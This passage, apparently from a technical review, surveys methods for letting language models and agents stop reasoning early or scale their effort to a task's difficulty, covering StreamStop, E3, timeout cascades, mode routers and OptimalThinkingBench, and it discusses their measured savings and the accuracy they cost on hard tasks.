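A learned rule may also save less on unfamiliar tasks, though stopping too late is a safer mistake than stopping too soon. When Nagle and colleagues trained the network only on coding problems, it removed just 4% of the reasoning on science questions, though accuracy was slightly higher than with science training. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, also trained probes on a model's internal states. The probes preserved performance while saving up to 60% of thinking tokens on data like the training data, but only up to 20% on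 other data.

### Detecting reflection that adds nothing

REFRAIN, introduced in *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), examines the content of the reasoning instead of the answer. Its two-stage detector identifies text that is both reflective and redundant. Reflection alone should not stop a model, because rechecking its work can reveal a new problem.

REFRAIN stops the model once the redundancy of its text passes a threshold, which it adjusts as it goes. It chooses the threshold with a bandit algorithm, a standard way of choosing among options whose value is uncertain. The algorithm favours thresholds that have worked well recently but also tries those it has tested less. This needs no further training of the model and no access to correct answers. Across four benchmarks and two families of models, REFRAIN used 20% to 55% fewer tokens than ordinary reasoning, with the same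 or better accuracy.

The other rules mostly leave the threshold to the developer, and a good value for one model and dataset rarely suits another. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) replaces that threshold with a limit, α, on the probability of a false alarm. An e-process is a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and tends not to grow if nothing has changed. In that case, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often it is checked. With α at 0.05, for example, a total of 20 would be enough to stop.

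Lee and colleagues run one such process to track evidence that the model has settled on an answer and another to track evidence that it should give up. Their method matched or beat rules that used a separate dataset to set their thresholds. The guarantee limits how often random variation is mistaken for a settled answer, but the model can still settle on a wrong answer.

None of these signals directly measures whether further reasoning is worthwhile. *OS-Pruner* (2026) comes closer by using reinforcement learning to train a separate stopping policy, which continues the reasoning only when the expected improvement in the answer justifies the extra tokens. This is a learned version of the rule that Horvitz and his colleagues set out in the 1980s.

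### A rule for agents

*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) proposes StreamStop, a system that also learns when further reasoning is worthwhile, but judges actions instead of final answers. Before each action, the agent's model begins to reason as usual. After every 16 tokens, a much smaller model, an unchanged Qwen3-1.7B, reads the task, the current observation and the reasoning so far. A small network attached to this smaller model decides whether to wait for more reasoning or to stop. When it stops, the agent's model chooses an action based on its reasoning so far.

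The reader needs only text, so StreamStop can work with a model whose internal states and probabilities are inaccessible. The reader only has to judge whether the large model has reasoned enough to choose an action, not choose the action itself.

Oh and Lee trained the network on recorded decisions. They let an agent reason fully before every action and saved the action it chose. They then had the same model choose an action at every checkpoint in that reasoning, including one before the reasoning began. They labelled a checkpoint 1 if its action was valid and matched the one chosen after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. They kept labelling after the first match because the model sometimes switched to a different action later. They collected about 2.1 million checkpoint actions from nearly 124,000 stretches of reasoning.

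In one of their examples, an agent shopping for a hoodie on WebShop wrote 2,271 tokens of reasoning before opening a product page. With StreamStop, it opened the same page after 224 tokens. In the reasoning that StreamStop cut, the agent considered moving to another page of results, then returned to its original idea. In another example, an agent on a page for women's shoes first considered selecting a size. StreamStop let it reason for 528 tokens, by which time it had noticed that the shoes were probably the wrong colour and decided to go back to the search. Dynasor, EAT and a fixed budget all stopped the reasoning earlier, and the agent selected the size. Oh and Lee picked these examples to illustrate their method, so they don't show how often it works.

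### What more waiting has to gain

During training, stopping at checkpoint t earns

R = γᵗ · y

where y is 1 if the action matches the one after full reasoning and 0 if it does not, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Each further checkpoint multiplies the possible reward by γ, so the network earns most by stopping as soon as the action is likely to match.

Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the action chosen now has a 0.80 chance of matching. Waiting ten more checkpoints, or 160 tokens, multiplies the reward by 0.99¹⁰, which is about 0.904. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a match rises to at least 0.80 / 0.904, or about 0.885. With a discount of 0.98, the chance would have to reach 0.979, and with 0.995 only 0.841. The trained network takes the discount as an input, so a developer can change this trade-off without retraining it.

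The penalty is a proportion of the reward, whereas the usual formula for the value of computation subtracts a fixed amount. If the chance of a match is 0.40, ten more checkpoints must raise it by 0.042 to be worthwhile, half the gain needed at 0.80. If the chance is already above 0.904, ten more checkpoints are never worthwhile, because even a certain match would then earn less than stopping now.

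With a discount of 0.99, the reward can favor stopping early despite a substantial chance of a mismatch. When one of the models reasoned in full on WebShop, it used an average of 713 tokens per decision, or about 45 checkpoints. A guaranteed match after that long has a reward of about 0.64, the same as the expected reward for acting immediately with a 64% chance of a match. The reward also doesn't depend on how much a decision matters. A mismatch gets 0 whether it means opening the wrong product page on WebShop, which wastes a step or two, or buying the wrong product, which ends the task in failure.

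To train the network, Oh and Lee did not have to try out stopping decisions and observe the results. They already knew what action the model would have chosen at every checkpoint, so they could calculate the expected reward exactly:

J = Σ qₜ · γᵗ · yₜ

where qₜ is the probability that the network waits at every earlier checkpoint and stops at t. Training adjusts the network to raise J, averaged over the recorded decisions and a range of discounts.

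### Results with complete tasks

Matching recorded decisions is easier than completing a task, because an agent that takes a different action will face situations that are not in the recording. Oh and Lee therefore ran agents with StreamStop through 200 complete shopping tasks from WebShop and 149 complete science tasks from ScienceWorld. The table gives the success rate, its standard deviation between runs and, in brackets, the average number of reasoning tokens per task. "Best fixed budget" is the budget with the highest success rate among those Oh and Lee tested. They ran each test three times, or eight times with Gemini.

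| Method | WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano | ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 43.0 ± 2.2% (5,945) | 34.5 ± 3.5% (5,374) | 52.1 ± 4.8% (45,380) | 47.1 ± 2.8% (10,980) |
| No reasoning | 13.2 ± 1.8% (0) | 18.3 ± 1.5% (0) | 32.0 ± 1.7% (0) | 39.9 ± 2.5% (0) |
| Best fixed budget | 39.0 ± 1.0% (3,348) | 32.5 ± 3.0% (1,599) | 50.1 ± 1.7% (12,562) | 45.4 ± 2.1% (6,500) |
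| EAT, using the small reader | 33.2 ± 2.0% (2,369) | 29.5 ± 2.2% (2,035) | 48.8 ± 4.3% (15,095) | 49.2 ± 2.7% (8,596) |
| Dynasor | 31.7 ± 0.3% (2,082) | 36.2 ± 2.1% (2,338) | 48.1 ± 2.1% (17,868) | 44.6 ± 2.4% (7,718) |
| StreamStop, discount 0.99 | 42.8 ± 0.8% (3,464) | 36.3 ± 1.4% (3,263) | 49.2 ± 4.8% (21,665) | 46.1 ± 2.1% (8,977) |

StreamStop did best on WebShop with Qwen3.8-27B, where it used 42% fewer tokens than full reasoning and its success rate differed by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs. The tests show no sign of a loss in success rate, but they are too small to rule out one of a few points. StreamStop also beat the best fixed token budget by 3.8 points with nearly the same number of tokens. That lead is several times the variation between runs, and it is the study's strongest evidence that using the reasoning text to decide when to stop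 is better than always stopping after the same number of tokens.

With the same model on ScienceWorld, StreamStop had no such advantage. It succeeded on 49.2% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for a fixed budget of 576 tokens per decision, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the fixed budget used 42% fewer tokens, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For this model and these tasks, a developer would do better with the fixed budget.

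Oh and Lee chose that cap to match StreamStop's average token use on recorded decisions. In the actual tests, however, StreamStop used 784 tokens per decision, compared with 435 under the cap. The recorded decisions came only from successful runs, while the tests also included runs in which the agent was failing. A rule that waits until the chosen action stops changing will probably wait longer when the agent is struggling, whereas a cap limits the number of tokens used.

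With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, EAT had a higher success rate than StreamStop (49.2% compared with 46.1%) and used slightly fewer tokens. The gap of 3.1 points may well be real, even though the two ranges in the table overlap, because each figure is an average of eight runs and the gap is about two and a half times its standard error. However, this is the most favourable to EAT of several possible comparisons. With a discount of 0.98, StreamStop scored 47.1%, which reduces the gap to 2.1 points.

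Gemini's results reveal little about savings in practice. Google does not expose the model's raw reasoning, so Oh and Lee turned reasoning off and had Gemini write a long plan instead. They then gave the model only the part of the plan that each rule selected. Gemini had already written the whole plan, so stopping early saved no money. An actual saving would require a service that shows the reasoning as the model writes it and lets the user cancel the rest.

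On WebShop with Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from Nvidia, StreamStop scored 1.8 points higher than full reasoning. Oh and Lee suggest that full reasoning may have led the model to abandon good actions. That is possible, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Dynasor did as well as StreamStop with 28% fewer tokens, although with Qwen it had scored more than 11 points below full reasoning. How useful repeated answers are evidently depends on the model.

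Oh and Lee did not compare StreamStop with simply lowering the effort level. They ran Qwen3.8 at extra-high effort and told it to keep its reasoning brief, but it still wrote an average of 1,656 tokens before each action on ScienceWorld. A lower setting might have saved many of the same tokens without a reader, including part of the 42% saved on WebShop.

The reader added little delay, though it ran on a separate graphics processor. On the open models, waiting for it took a median of 0.56% of the time needed for a decision. The token counts exclude the reader's work and the trial answers that Dynasor generates.

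### Agreement and success

The recorded decisions help explain why StreamStop's advantage varied so much. Oh and Lee compared how often the action matched the one after full reasoning when StreamStop and a fixed budget used the same average number of tokens:

| Setting | StreamStop | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano | 89.2% | 77.5% |
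| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.8% | 89.9% |

On ScienceWorld with Qwen, reading the reasoning raised agreement by less than a point, so StreamStop's failure to beat the cap is unsurprising. Reading the reasoning helped more on WebShop with Qwen, where a version of the network given the task and the current page but not the reasoning matched only 92.5% of actions. This suggests that how much reasoning a decision needs was hard to judge from the task and page alone.

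Small differences in agreement add up over a task. The agent made about eight decisions per WebShop task. If mismatches were independent, it would match full reasoning on every decision in 85% of tasks at 98.0% agreement, but in only 71% at 95.8%. That could account for StreamStop's lead over the fixed budget on these tasks.

Yet matching the actions chosen after full reasoning is a much stricter standard than completing the task. ScienceWorld tasks took about 28 decisions, so even at 91.6% agreement the agent would match full reasoning throughout in only about 9% of them. But its success rate fell by only three points, from 52.1% to 49.2%, so many of the mismatched actions must have been equally good or easy to recover from. Gemini's results support this, since StreamStop matched the full plan's actions almost perfectly on recorded decisions but had no clear advantage in completing tasks.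 A rule that targets agreement will therefore sometimes keep an agent reasoning just to reproduce a choice that does not affect the outcome.

### What the rule cannot correct

StreamStop trains its network to match the action the agent takes after full reasoning, even when that action is wrong. With full reasoning, Qwen failed on more than half of the WebShop tasks. Oh and Lee reduced this problem by training only on decisions from successful runs, but those runs can still contain mistakes.

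This target also prevents the network from learning to stop before the model abandons a correct answer. Yang, Si and colleagues found problems that a model solved only if it stopped this early. If an agent switches from a correct action to a wrong one, StreamStop labels the correct action 0 and the wrong one 1, which trains the network to wait for the wrong action. Dropping failed runs removes many of these cases, but it also removes the evidence that stopping earlier would have helped. TERMINATOR has the same limitation because its target is the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

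Like the labels for Ares, the training data come only from successful runs, so they contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. Oh and Lee acknowledge that the data may not cover every situation an agent reaches after stopping early.

The other main limit is that StreamStop shortens the reasoning before an action without checking whether the action is needed. SR2AM took 73 messages to confirm an answer it already had. If each of its searches matched the one it would have chosen after full reasoning, StreamStop would count every search as a success. The agent would still take all the same steps, with less reasoning before them.

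The test results also show that almost all of the saving came from shorter reasoning rather than fewer steps. Dividing the tokens per task by the tokens per decision gives the approximate number of decisions. On WebShop, Qwen made about 8.3 decisions with full reasoning and 8.2 with StreamStop. On ScienceWorld, it made about 27.4 and 27.6, respectively.

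## Estimating how much work a task needs before starting

On a simple task, many of the actions that StreamStop leaves in place may be unnecessary. E3, short for "Estimate, Execute, Expand", tries to avoid them by judging the size of a task before starting it. Junjie Yin and Xinyu Feng proposed it in July 2026 in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*

Yin and Feng's motivating example is an edit to a personal website. The home page has two email links, and the agent is told to replace the second link's icon with the markup used for the first. The image is already in the project, so the task needs only a two-line edit. Yin and Feng say a capable agent may still spend several minutes rereading the icon library and the site's structure before making the change, even if it has edited the same site many times.

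E3 has three stages:

1. **Estimate:** A simple rule reads the instruction. If it names a file and quotes the text to change, the rule assumes that the edit affects one place. Phrases such as "across the codebase" suggest a project-wide change. If the wording settles nothing, E3 runs one search and counts the matches.
2. **Execute:** E3 takes the smallest path likely to work. For one place, it finds the text, edits it and checks the result. For several places, it edits every match. For a project-wide change, it also follows imports, the links through which one file uses code from another, to find places that the search missed.
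3. **Expand:** If the check fails, E3 moves up one level, keeps its search results and tries again.

The estimate can be quick and optimistic because the third stage gives the agent a way to recover from underestimating the task.

### Measuring the waste

Yin and Feng combine four kinds of effort into one cost:

C = seconds + 0.02 × tokens + 0.5 × tool calls + 1.5 × files read in full

On the icon task, a simulated read-everything-first agent opened all seven project files and used 1,844 tokens, for a cost of 66.8 units. E3 read no file in full and used 248 tokens, for a cost of 9.5 units. The lowest cost of any sufficient path was 6.0 units.

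Their redundancy ratio expresses the waste as a multiple of that minimum:

redundancy = (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

For the agent that read everything, the ratio is (66.8 − 6.0) / 6.0, or about 10.1. For E3, it is (9.5 − 6.0) / 6.0, or about 0.6. A ratio of 0 means no waste, and a ratio of 1 means the agent used twice what it needed. Yin and Feng calculate the ratio only for successful runs, since a failed run is not efficient, even if it used little.

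### The simulated tasks

The icon task is one of 121 in their benchmark, MSE-Bench. It runs in a simulator without a language model. The agents are hand-written programs that can make any edit correctly once they have seen the relevant text, so they differ only in what they look at.

In 41 tasks, the agent has to change one place in the code. In another 40, it has to change two places that a text search will find. The last 40 are the hardest because they add a third place that uses a different name, so the agent can find it only by following imports. In 18 of these last 40, the instruction sounds like a request for a small local edit.

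Yin and Feng compared E3 with three other policies. One reads everything first. The second follows a fixed ReAct loop of searching, editing the matches and testing. The third, adaptive retrieval, reads every matching file in full, follows imports if the matches span several files, and always runs the full tests.

| Policy | Success | Average cost | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
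| Fixed ReAct loop | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29, solved tasks only |
| Adaptive retrieval | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
| Cheapest sufficient path | – | 11.7 | 0 |

The paper's headline saving of 85% is relative to the policy that reads everything, which Yin and Feng designed as an extreme case. E3 saved 16% relative to adaptive retrieval, which also solved every task. That 16% depends on the weights in the cost formula. When Yin and Feng tried 4,000 random sets of weights, E3 almost always kept a saving over adaptive retrieval, but the median saving was 9.3%.

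Reading everything was most redundant on the easiest tasks, with a ratio of 22.1, compared with 11.0 on the middle tier and 5.4 on the hardest. Yin and Feng acknowledge that this is partly arithmetic. The policy does about the same amount of work on every task, while the minimum needed rises with difficulty. If reading everything always took 120 units of work, it would waste 114 units on a task that needs 6, a ratio of 19, and 100 units on a task that needs 20, a ratio of 5. The pattern therefore does not show that an agent is more careless on easy tasks.

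On the hardest tier, adaptive retrieval had a redundancy of 0.42, compared with 0.73 for E3. Adaptive retrieval follows imports from the start, while E3 often tries a smaller edit first and has to extend it. E3 cost about 20% more on these tasks and a little over 40% less on the two easier tiers. At those rates, adaptive retrieval would be cheaper overall if somewhat more than half of the tasks were in the hardest tier.

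### What the estimate and the second attempt contribute

Yin and Feng tested E3 with each of its distinctive stages removed one at a time. Without expansion, success fell from 100% to 85.1% because the agent failed all 18 hard tasks with misleadingly simple instructions. Its average cost also fell to 14.9, but only because it gave up on tasks that needed more work.

Without the estimate, the agent started every task at the smallest level and expanded when necessary. It still solved every task, but its average cost rose by 20%, to 22.2, about the same as adaptive retrieval's. In this benchmark, E3's advantage over adaptive retrieval depends entirely on the estimate.

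The estimate might have worked only because Yin and Feng wrote both its rules and the task instructions. To test this, they reworded every instruction to avoid the phrases the rules match. The share of tasks that E3 sized correctly fell from 85.1% to 66.9%, and it underestimated all 40 of the hardest tasks. E3 still solved every task, and its cost rose by only 8.7%.

That result depends on a check that never misses an incomplete edit. If the tests did not cover the third place, E3 would finish after changing two and report success. A better estimate would make this error less likely, but expansion could not correct it because no failed test would trigger it.

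### A small trial with GPT-4o

Yin and Feng also tried the idea with a real model, GPT-4o. They gave it five editing tasks in toml, a small open-source Python library, and ran each task three times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to read everything first, another asked for an ordinary ReAct loop, and the third described E3. They checked the results with hidden tests.

| | Read everything | ReAct | E3 |
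|---|---|---|---|
| Average files read | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average tokens | 98,611 | 83,878 | 80,503 |
| Average time | 192 s | 166 s | 158 s |
| Successful runs | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

E3 used 18% fewer tokens than the agent prompted to read everything, but only 4% fewer than ReAct, the only method that succeeded every time. E3's single failure came from the provider's rate limit, not a wrong edit. E3 used fewer tokens than ReAct overall because of one task, renaming in a large file, where it used about 76,000 tokens and ReAct used 116,000. On the other four tasks, E3 used about 8% more tokens than ReAct on average.

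The simulated agent that read everything opened 8.5 files on average, but in the trial GPT-4o never averaged more than four on any task, even when told to read them all. The simulator can therefore differ greatly from a real agent, so the 85% saving is a poor guide to what E3 would save in practice.

The simulator also can't show whether wider reading prevents mistakes, because its agents never make a wrong edit to text they have seen. A real model might misunderstand a function until it has read the code that calls it. The simulator is deterministic, so it doesn't reproduce the variation between a real model's runs either. *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software agents, cites a finding that repeated runs of one model on the same task can differ up to 30-fold in the number of tokens used. With three runs per task, a 4% difference could easily be chance.

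The path that takes the least work is also unknown in real projects, so nobody can calculate the redundancy ratio exactly. *ContextBench* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It compares the code an agent retrieves with the code people verified as necessary, and separately measures how often the agent returns to material it has already seen.

### Starting small with real models

Other researchers have tested the same principle, a small attempt followed by a bigger one if a check fails, by changing the model or its reasoning instead of the number of files it reads. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) recorded runs of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and a much larger one, GLM-4.7, on 466 SWE-bench Verified issues. They then calculated what would have happened if the small model had always gone first and the large one had started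 afresh whenever the small one failed or ran out of time.

This would have cut computing by 16.4% compared with always using the large model, from 2,585 GPU-hours to 2,160. The success rate would have risen slightly, from 71.2% to 73.4%, since many issues got two attempts. But the average time per issue would have doubled, from 41.6 minutes to 84.5.

Estimating difficulty beforehand added little. A simulated router that was given every issue's difficulty label and sent the hard ones straight to the large model saved 17.9%. A router that was always wrong used only 2,623 GPU-hours, 1.5% more than the large model alone, partly because few issues were hard.

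However, the labels record how long a person would need, not whether the small model would succeed. The "perfect" router sent every medium issue to the small model first, even though that model solved only 36% of them. Estimating the model's own chance of success could save more, as suggested by the Ares router, which is trained on its agent's failures.

Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, turned on reasoning in the same model after it had failed several times. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next first attempted 225 programming exercises without reasoning and saw the test output after each failure. In one run, the success rate fell from 60% on the second try to 20% on the fourth, then rose to 46% on the first try with reasoning. Across the runs, schedules that switched to reasoning solved 215 to 222 exercises, while ten tries without reasoning solved 205.

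These schedules solved more exercises than quick tries alone but took longer, with a median of 10.9 to 14.8 seconds per solution compared with 10.3. Leaving reasoning on from the start raised the median to two and a half minutes. Switching to reasoning after two quick tries instead of four made the runs longer and did not clearly solve more exercises, so a second or third quick attempt can be worth making before a slower one.

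An agent that expands its effort also has to decide what to keep from its earlier work. E3 keeps its search results. Hudes found that after four quick tries, starting the reasoning in a fresh conversation solved 219 and 222 exercises in two runs, compared with 215 to 217 when the model kept the old conversation. The difference is small, but it is plausible that facts about the code remain useful while a record of failed attempts makes the model more likely to repeat its mistakes.

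Both studies used the benchmark's tests to decide whether an attempt had failed. A developer fixing a new bug often has no test to check whether a fix is correct, so the savings would be harder to achieve.

### One choice at the start

Three other systems also judge a task before starting it, but then commit to one way of working. In *A²FM*, OPPO's AI Agent Team (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to begin each response by naming one of three modes. The model answers directly in instant mode, thinks first in reasoning mode, and can search the web, read pages and run code in agentic mode.

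The model first imitated about 11,000 examples of the three modes. During reinforcement learning, it attempted each question three times in each mode and three more times in a mode of its own choice. If instant mode usually succeeded, a correct answer in either of the other modes earned only

reward = 1 − p²

where p is the share of the nine forced attempts that were correct. If eight of the nine were correct, the reward would be about 0.21, compared with 1 for a correct instant answer. If all nine were correct, reasoning or using tools would earn nothing, the same as a wrong answer. On harder questions, the model paid no penalty for the slower modes.

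On general-knowledge benchmarks, choosing a mode cost $0.0049 per correct answer, compared with $0.0089 for always reasoning and $0.0073 for always using agentic mode. The model answered 61.1% of the easy SuperGPQA questions instantly, but only 5.3% of the difficult ones.

The model got some questions wrong because it chose the wrong mode. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 16.7% when it chose the mode itself and 20.6% when forced to use agentic mode, a difference of about 20 questions out of 500. On GAIA, it scored 57.3% and 60.7%, a difference of only three or four questions. On BrowseComp, where every question needs a search, it chose the wrong mode 6% of the time because it overestimated its own knowledge and didn't use the tools.

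A²FM cannot correct such a mistake by changing modes partway through a response. Its training discourages switching, since a response that starts in instant mode and then calls a tool breaks the required format and receives no reward.

*Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents BoundaryRouter, which makes a similar choice without training a model. It sends each question either to GPT-4o for a direct answer or to a full research agent. Both systems first answer 87 sample questions, and the router stores their answers and response times but not the correct answers. For each new question, a language model looks up similar cases, follows a fixed list of steps to compare how the two systems did, and picks a system.

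On questions outside the stored set, GPT-4o alone was right 64% of the time and took 4.5 seconds on average. The agent was right 87% of the time but took 232 seconds. BoundaryRouter was right 77% of the time and took 92 seconds, so it took 60.6% less time than the agent but was ten percentage points less accurate.

Its most serious mistake is to send GPT-4o a question that needs the agent, because the user then gets a wrong answer and nothing triggers another attempt. Sending the agent a question that GPT-4o could answer mostly wastes time. In one example, both systems answered a factual question correctly, but GPT-4o took 2.1 seconds and the agent took 123.9.

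When GPT-5 made the choices, the routing score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.83 on the stored questions to 0.61 on new ones. The first score is inflated because the router could look up the question it was judging. On new academic questions, the router was especially poor at recognising the few that needed the agent.

In *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave their router six methods to choose from: answering directly, reasoning step by step, following a ReAct loop, planning and then executing, criticising and revising an answer, or writing code. They ran four models on 761 tasks with all six methods and labelled each task with the successful method that used the least compute. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the task's text.

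On 229 held-out tasks, the router averaged 53.1% across the four models, compared with an average of 50.3% when each model used its best single method. For GPT-5, the gain was 1.8 points, or about four tasks, and the router used about half as many tokens per task as ReAct. Choosing the right method every time would have scored 68.9%, but the model effectively gets several attempts at each task under that measure, as in DiffAdapt's idealised test.

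The router can cause a wrong answer by picking a method that is either too simple or too elaborate. When asked to name an actor's role in a Polish television series, GPT-5 without tools guessed wrong, while three of the methods that could search found the right name. On a statistics question about testing dialysis machines and towels, the direct answer was correct, but three of the more elaborate methods reached a wrong one. One of them then reviewed its answer and judged it satisfactory. The router runs only the method it has picked, so it would not detect either mistake.

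Adding a second attempt to these systems would require some sign that the first had failed, and most questions come without a test to check the answer. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) tried switching from Qwen3.5-9B to a stronger model when there was a visible sign of trouble, such as a tool error, a missing answer or a refusal to answer. Only 11% of the small model's failures showed such a sign, and the stronger model repaired 22% to 23% of those, or about one in 40 of all failures. It could repair 32% to 45% of the failures that showed no such sign.

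## Testing whether saved effort costs success on hard tasks

If most failures give no visible sign, a developer cannot count on noticing that a cheaper way of working fails more often. The reliable way to find out is to run it and the original on tasks with known answers. Even then, the average over all tasks can hide the damage. Suppose a test has 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, with these invented results:

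| | Full reasoning | Shortened reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 86 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Hard tasks solved | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All tasks solved | 92% | 91% |
| Tokens per easy task | 1,000 | 200 |
| Tokens per hard task | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Total tokens | 190,000 | 58,000 |

The shortened version saves 69% of the tokens and lowers average success by only one percentage point, but it solves half as many hard tasks. If half of the developer's real work were hard, it would lower the success rate from about 78% to 64%. Averages can also mislead about resource use. E3 used fewer resources than adaptive retrieval overall but more on the hardest tasks.

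### A benchmark with an easy half and a hard half

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, scored models on both kinds of question. The work later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

For the easy half, Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, wrote simple questions with answers in 72 subjects, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. It then answered each question eight times, and a question was kept only if all eight answers matched the original. The easy half consists of the 1,327 questions that remained and 133 of the easiest problems from the MATH dataset.

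Llama-4-Maverick also graded most of the easy half, so its misconceptions could go uncorrected at every stage. In one example of overthinking, a model had to name the layer of the atmosphere that protects Earth from ultraviolet radiation. It wavered between the ozone layer and the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer, and chose the stratosphere. The grader marked that wrong, though the question is arguably ambiguous.

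For the hard half, Aggarwal and colleagues chose tasks on which a small model with thinking beat a large model without it by a set margin. They compared Qwen3-1.7B with thinking against Qwen3-235B-A22B without it on 100 kinds of reasoning puzzle and four maths benchmarks. Eleven kinds of puzzle qualified, including mazes and Go problems, with 50 questions each. Two maths competitions also qualified, with 60 problems in total. The hard score weights the puzzles and the maths equally, so the 60 maths problems count for as much as the 550 puzzles.

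On the easy half, a correct answer that uses k thinking tokens earns

1 − k / 1,000

and a wrong answer, or one that takes 1,000 tokens or more, earns nothing. If E is the average of these scores and H is the accuracy on the hard half, the combined score is

F = 2 · E · H / (E + H)

which stays close to the lower of the two. Here are some of the 33 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Thinking tokens, easy half | Easy score | Hard accuracy | Combined |
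|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, not thinking | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |

Thinking nearly tripled the large Qwen model's success on hard questions but lowered its combined score. With thinking, the model answered 98.3% of the easy questions correctly, but it usually used too many tokens to earn much credit. The combined score depends on the choice of a 1,000-token limit, and a user who cares mostly about hard problems would rank the thinking mode higher.

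### What the remedies gained and lost

Aggarwal and colleagues then tested published models that other developers had trained to think less. L1 uses reinforcement learning to make a model keep to a requested length. VeriThinker trains a model to check solutions, and AdaptThink trains one to choose whether to think. Model merging combines the weights of two models that write at different lengths.

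| Model | Thinking tokens, easy half | Tokens, hard half | Hard accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,172 | 11,763 | 23.6% | 24.5 |
| with VeriThinker | 689 | 5,954 | 19.4% | 27.4 |
| with SB-DS | 110 | 3,155 | 14.5% | 24.3 |
| with L1 | 1,037 | 2,853 | 21.8% | 20.8 |
| with AdaptThink | 211 | 10,224 | 25.4% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 13,858 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| with model merging | 1,024 | 11,738 | 46.5% | 38.2 |
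| with L1 | 867 | 4,867 | 34.6% | 28.5 |

Five of the six remedies lowered accuracy on the hard half of the questions. AdaptThink did not, but it cut tokens on those questions by only 13%. Model merging cut them by 15% and lost just 1.2 points of accuracy. Both methods saved tokens mainly on easy questions. On Qwen3-8B, L1 cut tokens on hard questions by 65% and lost 13.1 points of accuracy.

L1 nevertheless raised Qwen3-8B's combined score by 4.2 points, because the easy half improved. The combined score can therefore rise when a method trades hard-task accuracy for gains on easy tasks, which the benchmark was meant to expose, so checking for harm requires looking at hard accuracy separately. Hard accuracy can also hide a larger loss on one type of task. L1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's hard accuracy by only 1.8 points, but the model's puzzle score rose by 2.3, so its competition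 maths score must have dropped by about 6.

Milder remedies had smaller effects. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their thinking on easy questions by 23% and lowered accuracy on hard questions by 1.1 points. A router that sent questions it classified as simple to the non-thinking mode nearly doubled the average combined score, from 24.3 to 46.9, but lowered accuracy on hard questions from 45.9% to 41.7%.

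The benchmark contains only single questions. A model that underthinks on one gives a wrong answer and gets no feedback, whereas an agent may be able to recover from a hasty action.

### Length penalties by difficulty

A simple length penalty makes hard questions less rewarding to solve. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, used this one in their experiments:

reward = y − L / L_max

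where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length and L_max is the longest length allowed. A correct answer that needs the whole allowance earns 0, the same as an instant wrong answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed penalty can outweigh the reward for a long correct answer, while a penalty mild enough for hard problems does little to shorten easy ones.

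A method called ALP addresses this by multiplying the penalty by the share of attempts at the question that were correct. If 15 of 16 attempts are correct, almost the full penalty applies, and if only two are, an eighth of it applies. DAST also adjusts the penalty to difficulty. CARE, which He and colleagues propose, compares the accuracy of the shorter half of the attempts with that of the longer half. It penalises length if the shorter attempts were right more often, and rewards it if the longer ones were.

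They trained Qwen3-4B with each method on the same maths problems and tested it on three competitions and the easier MATH-500:

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 50.8% | 23.3% | 90.2% | 11,078 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.9% | 52.6% | 26.0% | 91.5% | 7,767 |
| ALP | 50.8% | 50.4% | 27.8% | 90.6% | 7,389 |
| DAST | 32.5% | 36.8% | 20.4% | 86.7% | 11,811 |
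| CARE | 52.9% | 55.6% | 28.6% | 92.4% | 6,907 |

The model trained with DAST scored 14 points lower than the untrained model on each AIME competition, but only 3.5 lower on MATH-500, and it saved no tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the same method improved on the untrained model in all four tests, so a penalty that is safe for one model may harm another.

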